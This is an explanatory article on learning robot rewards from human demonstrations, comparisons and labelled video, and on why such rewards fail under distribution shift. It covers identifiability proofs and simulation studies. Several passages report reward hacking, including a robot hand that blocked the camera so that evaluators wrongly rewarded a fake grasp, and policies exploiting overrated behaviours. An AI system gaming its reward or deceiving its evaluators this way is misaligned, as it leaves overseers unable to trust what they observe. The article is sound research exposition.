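# Rewards Learned from Human Demonstrations in Robotics, and Whether They Can Be Trusted Under Distribution Shift

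## How robots learn a reward from people, and what distribution shift does to it

In robotics, reward learning means giving a robot its goal through a *reward model*, a function fitted to human data. People show the robot a task, compare its attempts or label recordings of them. Engineers then fit the reward model to score behaviour in line with that evidence, and the robot acts, or trains, to score well. The idea goes back to about 2000, and large networks pretrained on images and text have lately widened its use. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 reward models that draw on such networks.

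Every reward model is trained on a limited set of recordings, and robots soon meet situations outside it. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the training data and those in which people later use the model. Most machine learning methods assume that the two come from the same distribution. *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) describes how robots perform worse, sometimes dangerously, when this assumption fails. With a reward model, shift can also give the robot a wrong goal, which it may pursue very competently.

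### One task, and three ways to teach it

Suppose a household robot has to carry a mug of coffee from the kitchen counter to a desk with a laptop on it. At each moment, the robot receives camera images and the positions of its joints, and it chooses a movement. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that actions lead from one state of the world to the next, and they describe, for instance, how far the coffee tilts when the arm speeds up. A *trajectory* is any possible sequence of states and actions, even if no one has carried it out, and a *rollout* is one recorded attempt by the policy or a person.

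A *reward* is a number that scores states, actions or whole rollouts. The *true reward* is the score the people in the household would give. They would score a full mug standing on the desk high, a spill lower, and coffee in the keyboard very low. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot tries the task many times, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make behaviour with a high total reward more frequent.

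Engineers could skip the reward, record a person steering the arm, and train a policy to copy the person's actions. Copying works while the robot stays close to what the person did. But a small error takes the arm to a position that no demonstration passed through, where the policy has nothing to copy and is likely to err again, so errors compound. Copying also captures the movements without their purpose. If someone slides the desk a metre to the left, the copied movements may end in mid-air, whereas a reward for an upright mug on the desk still applies, and the robot can search for new movements that earn it. Some tasks are also impossible for people to demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human body, whose good behaviour a person can recognise but not produce.

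The other alternative is to write the reward by hand, which is difficult even for simple tasks. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that pushing a peg into a hole needs a non-trivial reward function when the robot sees only camera pixels. For the coffee task, someone would have to decide how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid spilling a drop, and how close to the laptop is too close. Abbeel and Ng described the same problem for driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Drivers balance many aims and can seldom say how much weight they give each one. A rough formula is risky too, since a robot may satisfy it without doing what its owner wanted.

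So there is a decent case for learning the reward, but it depends on the reward remaining valid in situations the demonstrations do not cover, since that was the advantage over copying.

### Rewards from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations, assuming that the demonstrator behaved nearly optimally for it. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) derived three algorithms for the problem and encountered a difficulty that the field still faces: many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, every behaviour is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates with a heuristic that favours rewards under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

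Eight years later Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the matter in terms of probability. People are inconsistent, so a demonstrator will often take a good trajectory and occasionally a worse one. In the maximum entropy model, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′))

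Here τ is a trajectory, R(τ) is its total reward, and the sum runs over all candidate trajectories, including τ. The model is named after the maximum entropy principle, which is used to derive it. Many probability distributions reproduce the average features of the demonstrated paths, such as how many miles of motorway they contain. The principle selects the one that adds no preference beyond that match, and that distribution has this exponential form. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Fitting the model means adjusting R until the demonstrated trajectories are as probable as possible.

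Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each road segment by features such as speed and number of lanes, and learned one set of reward weights for all destinations. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72% for a rule that always predicts the fastest route. This is fair evidence that a learned reward can carry over to new trips. But the held-out trips came from the same drivers and road network, so the experiment didn't test whether the reward would carry over to another city.

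To apply the formula to the coffee robot, suppose it has three candidate trajectories, and the current reward model gives them rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

| Trajectory | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: carries the mug upright, around the laptop | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| B: carries the mug upright, over the laptop | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| C: drops the mug on the way | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

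The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities. If a person then demonstrates A, the fitting procedure makes A more probable by raising its reward and lowering the other two. The formula makes these changes proportional to +0.33 for A (one minus its probability), −0.24 for B and −0.09 for C.

In trajectory D, the robot sweeps the laptop onto the floor and sets the mug down in its place. D was not among the candidates, so its reward does not appear in the sum and the demonstration does not push it up or down. The demonstration fits equally well whether D's reward is −5 or +5. If D had been in the set with a reward of 5, the model would have assigned a 93% probability to the person choosing it, and the demonstration of A would have lowered D's reward sharply.

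When the robot meets D, the reward model still scores it, based on what D has in common with A, B and C. If the model learned to reward keeping the mug upright on the desk and far from the laptop, D scores very well on both.

In principle, the maximum entropy formula sums over all possible trajectories, including D. For a real arm, the full sum is infeasible to compute. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model within a "smaller fixed class of reasonably good paths", and later methods approximate the sum by sampling or by considering only trajectories near the demonstration. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, call the unstated set of options behind a demonstration risky because nobody observes it and a wrong guess about it can spoil the inference. Even with the full sum, some differences between rewards would remain undetermined, however many demonstrations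 there were.

### Rewards from comparisons

Instead of demonstrating, a person can watch two rollouts and pick the better one. The usual model of such choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

With the rewards above, a person should prefer A to B about 73% of the time, and A to C about 88% of the time. Christiano and colleagues, who used the formula to train neural networks as reward models, compare it to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. They asked people to choose between clips one or two seconds long, then fitted the reward to those choices, assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

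The formula resembles the maximum entropy formula because demonstrations and comparisons can both be modeled as approximately rational choices from a set of options, as Jeon and colleagues do. The set contains two options in a comparison and every possible trajectory in a demonstration. The coefficient that multiplies the reward inside the exponential is large for people who choose carefully and near zero for people who choose almost at random. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models both kinds of feedback this way, but applies the formula separately to each action in a demonstration.

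A comparison usually carries less information than a demonstration because it has only two options. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, two paths around a rug both end at the goal, so a preference between them reveals something about the rug but not about the goal. Scores learned from comparisons are also relative. Rewards of 12, 11 and 10 predict the same choices as 2, 1 and 0, so a high score does not by itself mean the behaviour is acceptable. Liang and colleagues add that such scores can only rank items like those compared in training, which limits their use for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

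A comparison also depends on what the person can see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an experiment in which a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to block the camera's view of it instead. On video this looked like a successful grasp, so the evaluators rewarded it. The experimenters dealt with that case by adding visual cues to the scene.

### Rewards from labelled video

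Many recent systems learn from progress or success labels on robot video. A *vision-language reward model* uses a network trained on images and text to score robot video against a written instruction such as "put the mug on the desk". A success label records whether the attempt worked, and a progress label records how far along it is. The easiest way to produce progress labels is to compute them from elapsed time, which requires no manual annotation. In a successful video of T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so frame 25 of 100 counts as 25% complete.

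The shortcut assumes that achievement advances with time, which is mostly true in successful demonstrations. But if the mug tips over at frame 60 and the arm carries on towards the desk, a model that has learned what frames 60, 70 and 80 of a success look like may score the rest of the video as steady progress. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the weakness of progress rewards in general, because the score may remain high after a step has gone wrong.

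Some developers turn videos of successful attempts into artificial failures, for example by playing them backwards, and train the model to give them low scores. This helps the model recognize backward motion, but a reversed video of a success doesn't show a robot dropping an object, which, as Liang and colleagues remark, happens forward in time.

### Three kinds of shift

The most familiar kind of distribution shift is a change of scenes and objects. In an example similar to one in *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a person repeatedly demonstrates keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop, meaning to teach a robot to keep liquids away from things that water can damage, but the robot learns to avoid laptops. The laptop is a *spurious feature* because it accompanied success in the training data but did not cause it. The robot will now make a pointless detour around a laptop when carrying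 a book, and it may carry a mug of coffee straight over a tablet. Amin and colleagues distinguish this from a second fault, in which the model learned the right preference among familiar objects but gives arbitrary scores to an object it has never met. A tester could discover the first fault by varying one object at a time, because a wrong rule errs in a consistent direction, but arbitrary scores have no such pattern to find.

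In a shift of dynamics, the room looks the same but actions have different consequences, perhaps because the mug is fuller, the floor is slippery, or the owner has replaced the arm with a stiffer one. A learned reward can depend on the old dynamics even though it is meant to describe goals, because the demonstrator chose movements under those dynamics, and any inference from the movements to the reward has to assume something about them. When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the exponential term by the probabilities of the transitions along the path, so a mistake about the dynamics can distort the fitted reward. If the old arm shook and the demonstrator moved slowly to compensate, the model may have learned that slowness is good in itself. Moving from a simulator to a real robot usually changes both appearance and dynamics, and roboticists call the resulting loss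 of performance the reality gap.

*Optimisation-induced shift* can occur even when the household stays the same, because training a policy to maximise the learned reward leads it to behaviour absent from the data. Suppose a reward model scores 999 kinds of behaviour correctly but scores one, sweeping the laptop away, far too high. It would be 99.9% accurate in a test on randomly chosen behaviours. But training favours behaviour with a high learned reward, so with enough trial and error the policy will probably learn to sweep the laptop away. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy gains learned reward from behaviour that the true reward does not favour.

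Christiano and colleagues encountered an early form of this problem in one variant of their method, where they gathered human-style comparisons only at the start of training and then stopped updating the reward model while the policy kept improving. The policy moved into situations that the comparisons had not covered, which led to what they call "bizarre behavior". In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. To remedy this, they kept collecting comparisons on the policy's latest behaviour, and they concluded that feedback generally has to continue throughout training. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same mechanism in rewards learned from robot demonstrations, where the policy reaches unfamiliar states and exploits spurious correlations there.

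Training against a reward model is only the most intense form of optimisation pressure. A robot can also keep its policy fixed, sample several actions, and carry out the one that the reward model scores highest. This also favours actions the model overrates, but less strongly, because the robot chooses among only a handful and the policy does not learn from the choice. Liang and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to be more accurate as the optimisation pressure on it grows. Sorting finished rollouts into better and worse requires only a roughly correct order, while training against the reward requires correct scores on behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

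The shifts also combine. A robot that keeps learning in a new home faces new objects and perhaps new dynamics, so its search for reward leads it into situations that the reward model's training data covers even less well than before.

### A wrong reward, or a policy that fails anyway

A robot can fail under distribution shift even when its reward is correct. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) imagine a robot trained in a factory on ceramic and metal mugs. Its new owner asks for a glass mug, and the robot crashes. If the owner wanted the glass mug handled like any other, the robot had the right goal but its policy failed to achieve it. Peng and colleagues distinguish this from a change in the reward itself, as when an owner considers the glass object a cup and does not want it fetched at all.

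Engineers can find out whether the policy or the reward model is at fault by having both the reward model and people score the failed rollout. A count of successes and failures cannot distinguish the two causes. If both scores are low, the reward model scored the failure correctly and the policy is at fault. More practice against the same reward may then repair it. If people reject the rollout but the model scores it highly, the result is a *false positive*, and more practice will tend to make the behaviour more frequent. Reward models also sometimes give low scores to good behaviour. This wastes training time, but engineers are likely to notice because they can see that the robot is not learning.

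### Silent failure

False positives are hardest to deal with when they are *silent failures*, meaning wrong scores that come without low confidence, an alarm or a drop in test accuracy. A neural network produces a number for any input of the right shape, and the number for an unfamiliar scene looks like any other. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on robot video, and none signalled when the video lacked the camera view needed to judge the task.

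Demonstration data make this kind of failure more likely because they consist almost entirely of successes. The people who collect demonstrations discard the bad ones, so a model trained on the rest sees motion, elapsed time and a mug near a desk occur together with success, and rarely sees one without the others. More demonstrations of the same kind do not help much, since they repeat the same coincidence. Developers often test a progress model by checking whether it scores later frames of successful videos higher than earlier ones, but any score that simply rises with time will pass this test.

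Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, describe a real robot instructed to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate. Some of the nuts landed outside the plate, but the scores from two of the reward models they examined kept rising frame by frame through the spill.

Engineers can estimate a reward model's uncertainty by training an *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained separately on the same task, and measuring how much the models disagree. Christiano and colleagues trained three models on resampled versions of their comparison data and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. They called this estimate of uncertainty crude and found that choosing clips this way made results worse on some tasks.

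Tian and colleagues doubt that uncertainty estimates can replace examples of failure. Calibrating a model's false positive rate requires knowing how often it gives high scores to failed attempts, which can't be measured from a dataset that contains none.

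## What can be proved about carrying a reward to new conditions

Many rewards explain the same demonstrations, as Ng and Russell found, so the robot may learn a different reward from the demonstrator's. This does no harm while both rewards lead to the same behaviour. But two rewards that do so in the kitchen where the demonstrations were recorded may lead to different behaviour in another kitchen. A reward is *identifiable* from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. For several common kinds of data, researchers have worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data, and which changes in conditions would make those rewards lead to different behaviour.

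### A branch the expert never visits

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of tiny tasks that each expose one weakness in learning from people. In the InitShift task, an agent walks down a small tree, turning left or right at the root and again at the next fork, and stops at one of four leaves. Only the leaves can carry a reward. The expert starts at the root and always heads for the best leaf, which is on the right. The learner starts at the left fork and can reach only the two leaves below it.

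The demonstrations contain nothing about those two leaves. The expert would go right whether their rewards were 3 and 1 or 1 and 3, so a learner with only demonstrations has to guess which leaf is better. A person who compared the two leaves directly would settle the question.

This is compatible with *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which describes transfer to new starting states as trivial to guarantee. That guarantee assumes the learner knows the expert's whole policy, including the choice the expert would make at the left fork. In InitShift the learner has only recorded trajectories, and an optimal expert never passes through that fork. A demonstrator who makes mistakes is more informative here. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that someone who takes every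 action with nonzero probability will, given unlimited recordings, reveal a policy for every reachable state, though fifty recordings of someone carrying coffee may contain no such mistakes.

### Potential shaping

Ambiguity remains even if the expert visits every state. *Potential shaping* changes a reward by moving some of it earlier or later along the route:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

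Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ is the next state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state.

Suppose the coffee robot drives from the counter through a doorway to the desk. It earns 10 for the move from the doorway to the desk, and γ is 0.9, so the total reward for the trip is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Let Φ be 5 at the doorway and 0 elsewhere. Entering the doorway adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Leaving it subtracts 5 one step later, which is discounted to 4.5, so the total is still 9. In general, shaping changes the total by −Φ of the starting state whichever route the robot takes, so the ranking of routes stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this holds under any dynamics.

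A reward model that takes only the current state and action as input can imitate shaping only by assuming where each action leads, and that assumption can become false when conditions change. Suppose that during training the command "right" took the robot from the counter to the doorway, while "left" left it at the counter. A shaped reward then gives 4.5 for "right" at the counter and 0 for "left". Later someone moves the furniture, so "right" runs into a chair and "left" leads to the doorway. The model still gives 4.5 for "right", and the robot, still at the counter, can repeat the command. Pushing against the chair forever gives a total discounted reward of 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45, while delivering the coffee gives 4.5.

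With the full formula, the same change of furniture would do no harm. The robot would get no reward for staying at the counter and a reward of 4.5 for reaching the doorway, whichever command took it there.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove the old dynamics from the learned reward. In adversarial IRL, two models train against each other. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from those of the current policy, and the policy learns to produce steps that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. The classifier calculates the probability that a step came from the expert as

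D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy would take action a in state s, and f is a function that the classifier learns.

If f may be any function of state and action, training drives it towards the advantage function, which measures how good each action is relative to the expert's policy under the training dynamics. A robot that maximises this mostly copies the expert, including in places where the expert's actions no longer work. Fu and colleagues therefore split the function into two parts:

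f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb any shaping in the learned reward. The engineer discards h and keeps g, which depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the state.

Fu and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour in one environment gives the right optimal policy under all dynamics, provided that the true reward is state-only and the training environment is decomposable. Decomposability makes it possible to separate a function of the current state from a function of the next state when only their sum is known. An environment is decomposable, for example, if the robot can get from any state to any other and can also stay where it is. They also state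 a converse, that only a state-only reward can work under all dynamics. This is too strong, because shaping that includes the next state depends on more than the current state but is harmless under all dynamics.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested transfer in simulation. The expert was a policy trained on a known reward, and the learning algorithm received recordings of the expert's behaviour but not the reward. In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, the method recovered the true reward. For continuous control tasks, a reward learned in one environment was used to train a new policy in another with substantially different dynamics. State-only rewards led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed. When the dynamics stayed the same, adversarial IRL did about as well as generative adversarial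 imitation learning (GAIL), a similar method that produces a policy but no reusable reward. The benefit therefore appeared when the dynamics changed, as the theory predicts, but the experts were simulated and their behaviour suited the method.

Later analyses kept the restriction that the true reward must depend only on the state. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) again requires this, and *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses algebra to re-examine the condition on the dynamics. The restriction can be a problem in robotics. An owner may object to a violent movement even if the mug arrives intact, and a reward for the mug's position cannot express that. Engineers can sometimes fix this by adding information to the state, such as the force applied a moment ago, but Skalse and colleagues point out that the data may not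 contain it.

### Redistribution over next states

Rewards that depend on the next state avoid the problem with the furniture, but they have another ambiguity when actions have random outcomes. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. The demonstrator cannot choose between A and B, only whether to take the action, so what matters is the average reward. Moving reward from one outcome to the other without changing the average is *next-state redistribution*, and it leaves the demonstrator's behaviour exactly as it was. If B becomes 90% likely after deployment, the averages separate:

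| Reward at A | Reward at B | Average with B at 50% | Average with B at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +10 | −10 | 0 | −8 |
| −125 | +125 | 0 | +100 |

All three rewards explain the demonstrations equally well. After deployment, a robot with the second reward would avoid an action that is neutral under the first, and a robot with the third would seek it out.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this freedom is almost total. Let P₁ be the probabilities of the next state during training and P₂ those in deployment. For any true reward R₁ and any chosen score L(s, a), there is a reward R₂ that meets both of these conditions:

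- Under P₁, the average of R₂ over next states equals the average of R₁, for every state and action.
- Under P₂, the average of R₂ equals L(s, a), for every state and action where P₁ and P₂ differ.

The proof solves two linear equations for each state and action, with the rewards for the possible next states as the unknowns. Two different probability distributions both sum to 1, so neither can be a multiple of the other, and the equations therefore always have a solution. Demonstrations under P₁ cannot distinguish R₂ from the true reward, yet R₂ can be chosen to favour any behaviour under P₂.

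Improving the robot can also cause the problem. Skalse and Abate describe a grid on which a robot slips during training. If it tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward might give 1 for each of these three moves, while another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 when the robot tries to go right, so both explain a robot that heads right. If engineers then fix the slipping, the first reward still gives 1 for going right, but the second gives −1.

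The lemma assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that the reward may depend on the next state, and that the learning method responds only to average outcomes. Methods that assume an optimal demonstrator meet this last condition, as do those that use the usual models of noisily rational demonstrators. If the reward depends only on the state, or on the state and action, redistribution disappears, but some potential shaping usually remains.

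The lemma also sets no limit on the size of the rewards, which matters a lot when the change in dynamics is small. If B's probability rises only from 50% to 51%, it takes rewards of +400 and −400 to produce an average of −8. With rewards between −10 and 10, the average could move by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate nevertheless find that the worst case does not improve for small changes, because they rescale rewards before measuring the distance between them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes the same problem as a hidden component of the reward. Any multiple of this component can be present without affecting behaviour under the training dynamics, but it affects behaviour under the new ones.

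A learning algorithm need not produce such a reward. Most algorithms are biased towards simple functions, so they are unlikely to assign rewards of −125 and +125 to two similar outcomes. Skalse and Abate accept that a learned reward may be close to the true one with high probability if true rewards tend to be simple and the algorithm is biased towards simple ones. The lemma shows that demonstrations alone cannot guarantee this closeness, but finding out how often trained networks go wrong requires experiments.

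### Comparisons and discounting

Asking people which of two behaviors is better can remove some of this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between all possible trajectory fragments determine the reward for every transition that can occur in training. If people compare only complete trajectories from the start, the ambiguity from potential shaping remains. Both proofs assume unlimited data and people who make errors at exactly the rate the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The errors are useful because people who always chose correctly would reveal only the order of the options, not how far apart they are.

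A complete set of comparisons can therefore reveal facts about the reward that no number of demonstrations would. But it leaves undetermined the reward of any transition that was impossible in training, and new dynamics may make those transitions possible.

Changing the discount factor γ causes a similar problem, even if the dynamics stay the same. Shaping works because an early bonus and a later penalty cancel, and γ determines how large each must be. Suppose the demonstrator's γ was 0.9, and the learned reward contains an extra 90 for entering a doorway and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. These cancel exactly for the demonstrator. If an engineer trains the robot with γ = 0.95, the penalty counts as 95, so the route through the doorway loses 5. Skalse and Abate prove that if a method cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping, it cannot guarantee transfer to a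 different discount factor, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. Engineers often choose γ to make training stable, and have little reason to think it matches the demonstrator's.

### Demonstrations under more than one set of dynamics

Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of feedback leave similar ambiguities while the environment stays fixed, and suggested collecting data in several environments. This helps because shaping that depends on state and action has to fit each environment's dynamics. A false bonus for "right" at the counter may be consistent with an expert's behaviour in one furniture layout but not after someone moves the chair.

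Earlier work had given an exact condition for recovering a reward, up to an added constant, from two experts who share it but act under different dynamics. The constant does not affect the choice of policy. The condition is a yes-or-no test on a matrix built from the two sets of dynamics, and it assumes that the learner knows both experts' policies perfectly.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the test can mislead when the learner has only demonstrations. Its example has two states and two actions, and the true reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. Under the first dynamics, the actions have no effect on the next state. Under the second, they have a tiny effect in only one of the states. This pair of dynamics passes the test, but the experts' behaviour contains almost no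 information about the true reward, and the negative of that reward explains the behaviour nearly as well. A policy trained on the reversed reward performs badly in a third environment where actions do affect the next state.

They replace the test with *principal angles*, which measure how far apart two flat spaces are. Each set of dynamics has a space of reward changes that leave the expert's behaviour unaffected. A small error in the demonstrations causes only a small error in the reward if two such spaces are far apart, but it can cause a large one if they almost coincide, much as two compass bearings taken from nearly the same spot locate a ship poorly.

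With this measure, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove two results. Demonstrations from at least two experts under sufficiently different dynamics can yield a reward that transfers to any dynamics, up to a chosen error. Demonstrations from one expert can yield a reward that transfers to dynamics close to the original. In both results, transfer means that a policy optimal for the learned reward scores almost as well under the true reward as the best possible policy.

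These results are consistent with Skalse and Abate's lemma. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider only rewards that depend on the state and action, which excludes next-state redistribution, and they limit the size of the rewards. They also assume that every policy visits every state with some frequency, which rules out an unvisited branch like the one in InitShift.

### Choosing which dynamics to demonstrate

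A laboratory can cheaply change the friction of a table or the weight of a mug, but skilled demonstrators are expensive. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore ask under which dynamics a learner should request its next demonstrations. In a warm-up phase, their algorithm goes through a fixed list of available dynamics in turn, collecting demonstrations and estimating the reward. It then calculates, for each set of dynamics, how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to small changes in different parts of the reward. It requests demonstrations under the dynamics that would reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain, updates the estimate and repeats.

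Villin and colleagues measure error as the largest loss of true reward under any dynamics on the list. They prove an upper bound on this error that falls roughly as 1/n after the warm-up, where n is the number of rounds. A longer list affects how long the warm-up takes but not the rate afterwards, so adding redundant dynamics does little harm.

For dynamics outside the list, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This term covers parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but do not affect behaviour in any of the available ones. For example, if the robot cannot reach the balcony in any practice layout, more demonstrations in those layouts cannot show what it should do there, and only a different layout can help.

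The experiments used environments small enough to solve exactly. In one group of experiments, each environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the learner could choose among 10 sets of dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 unseen dynamics. The table gives the worst loss of true reward, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. Rewards transferred about equally poorly between any two dynamics in the uniform training sets, while some pairs in the arbitrary sets were much more alike than others.

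| Method | Uniform set | Arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL with each dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL with one fixed dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions from one fixed dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the uniform sets, nearly all of the improvement came from using several dynamics, and choosing them carefully added little. The choice mattered more in the arbitrary sets, where some dynamics gave the same information as others. The last two rows are at odds with the usual argument for learning rewards, because with demonstrations from a single environment, the learned reward transferred worse than a plain copy of the expert's actions. The reward model had a separate parameter for every state and action, so it could absorb the old dynamics in the way that shaping allows.

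The second set of experiments used 100 random mazes with 49 positions and three possible goals. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The algorithm often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. These mazes were useful because the expert wandered at random in them, which showed that all the positions it could reach were worth the same.

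The theorem requires a warm-up, but nobody can calculate how long it must be from the available data, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the demonstrations. The version without a warm-up performed best, although the theorem does not quite cover it. This suggests that the proof requires more caution than these problems need.

### How well real robots fit the assumptions

The most obvious difficulty is that the theorems assume a finite set of states. An arm with seven joints, each recorded to one of 100 positions, has 100 trillion possible configurations, not counting camera images or the objects it handles. No learner can store a separate number for each, so it has to generalise from the states it has seen, and the theorems do not describe how a neural network will do this. The active method also has to find an optimal policy for each set of dynamics in use, which takes a fraction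 of a second in a small maze but could require a full training run for a robot.

Villin and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the learner only has to find the weights. If the features are the mug's tilt and its distance from the laptop, no weights can express a wish to keep liquids away from everything that water can damage. Demonstrations under more dynamics would not supply the missing feature. Villin and colleagues suggest using the last layer of a neural network, which computes a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers learned. The guarantee would then assume that those features are the right ones, even though trained networks can pick up spurious features.

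The learner also needs to know the dynamics under which the expert acted. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard models of demonstrators, if the assumed dynamics are wrong, nothing guarantees that the learned reward has the right optimal policies, even in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. A wrong estimate of how consistently the demonstrator chooses good actions is much less serious, since it only rescales the reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For a robot, an accurate model of friction and contact therefore matters more than an accurate estimate of this consistency.

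Near-optimal experts are also hard to find. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, as well as Villin and colleagues, extend their results to imperfect experts, but with an additional error that depends on how far the expert is from optimal. Collecting more demonstrations of the same quality does not remove this error. Varying the dynamics may increase it, because a person who is good at steering an arm may be clumsy when its stiffness or the weight of the mug changes. The demonstrations that are most informative in theory could then fit the model of the expert worst.

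Even a demonstrator who fits the model perfectly would rarely show the robot a serious mistake. Under the maximum entropy model, if sweeping the laptop off the desk were worth 10 less than going around it, and those were the only two options, the demonstrator would sweep it off about once in 22,000 attempts. Fifty demonstrations without a sweep would be good evidence that sweeping is worse, but little evidence of how much worse. They count as evidence at all only if the learner's candidate trajectories include sweeping.

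## Simulation experiments in which the true reward is known

On a real robot, experimenters cannot easily measure how often a trained network learns a wrong reward, because the true reward exists only in people's judgement. In a simulation, they can write down a true reward and hide it from the learner.

In the usual experiment, researchers generate rollouts of mixed quality and use the true reward to label which of two rollouts is better. They fit a reward model to most of these comparisons and test it on the rest. They then train one policy on the learned reward alone and another on the true reward, using the same algorithm, and score both by the true reward. The held-out comparisons reveal ordinary overfitting, and the policy trained on the true reward shows whether the algorithm can solve the task at all.

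### Three robot tasks and 52,326 comparisons

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues ran this experiment on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

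They trained an expert policy on the true reward, then degraded it by replacing a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. This produced 324 rollouts, which form 52,326 pairs. The simulator labelled every pair correctly, and the reward model's inputs contained all the information needed to determine the true reward. Another 60 rollouts supplied 1,770 test pairs. They then trained each policy for a million steps and averaged the results over three runs.

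| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Success of the policy trained on it | Success of the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In Feeding, part of the true reward falls as the distance between spoon and mouth grows, whichever side of the mouth the spoon is on. Most rollouts approached the face from the front, and the reward model learned to use the signed difference between the two positions instead of the distance. Suppose this difference is −30 when the spoon is 30 cm in front of the mouth and +20 when it is 20 cm behind. In simplified form, the two rules then give these scores:

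| Position of the spoon | Score by distance | Score by signed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | +20 |

The rules agree as long as the spoon stays in front of the face, so comparing two approaches from the front could not expose the error. The learned reward rewarded the robot for carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

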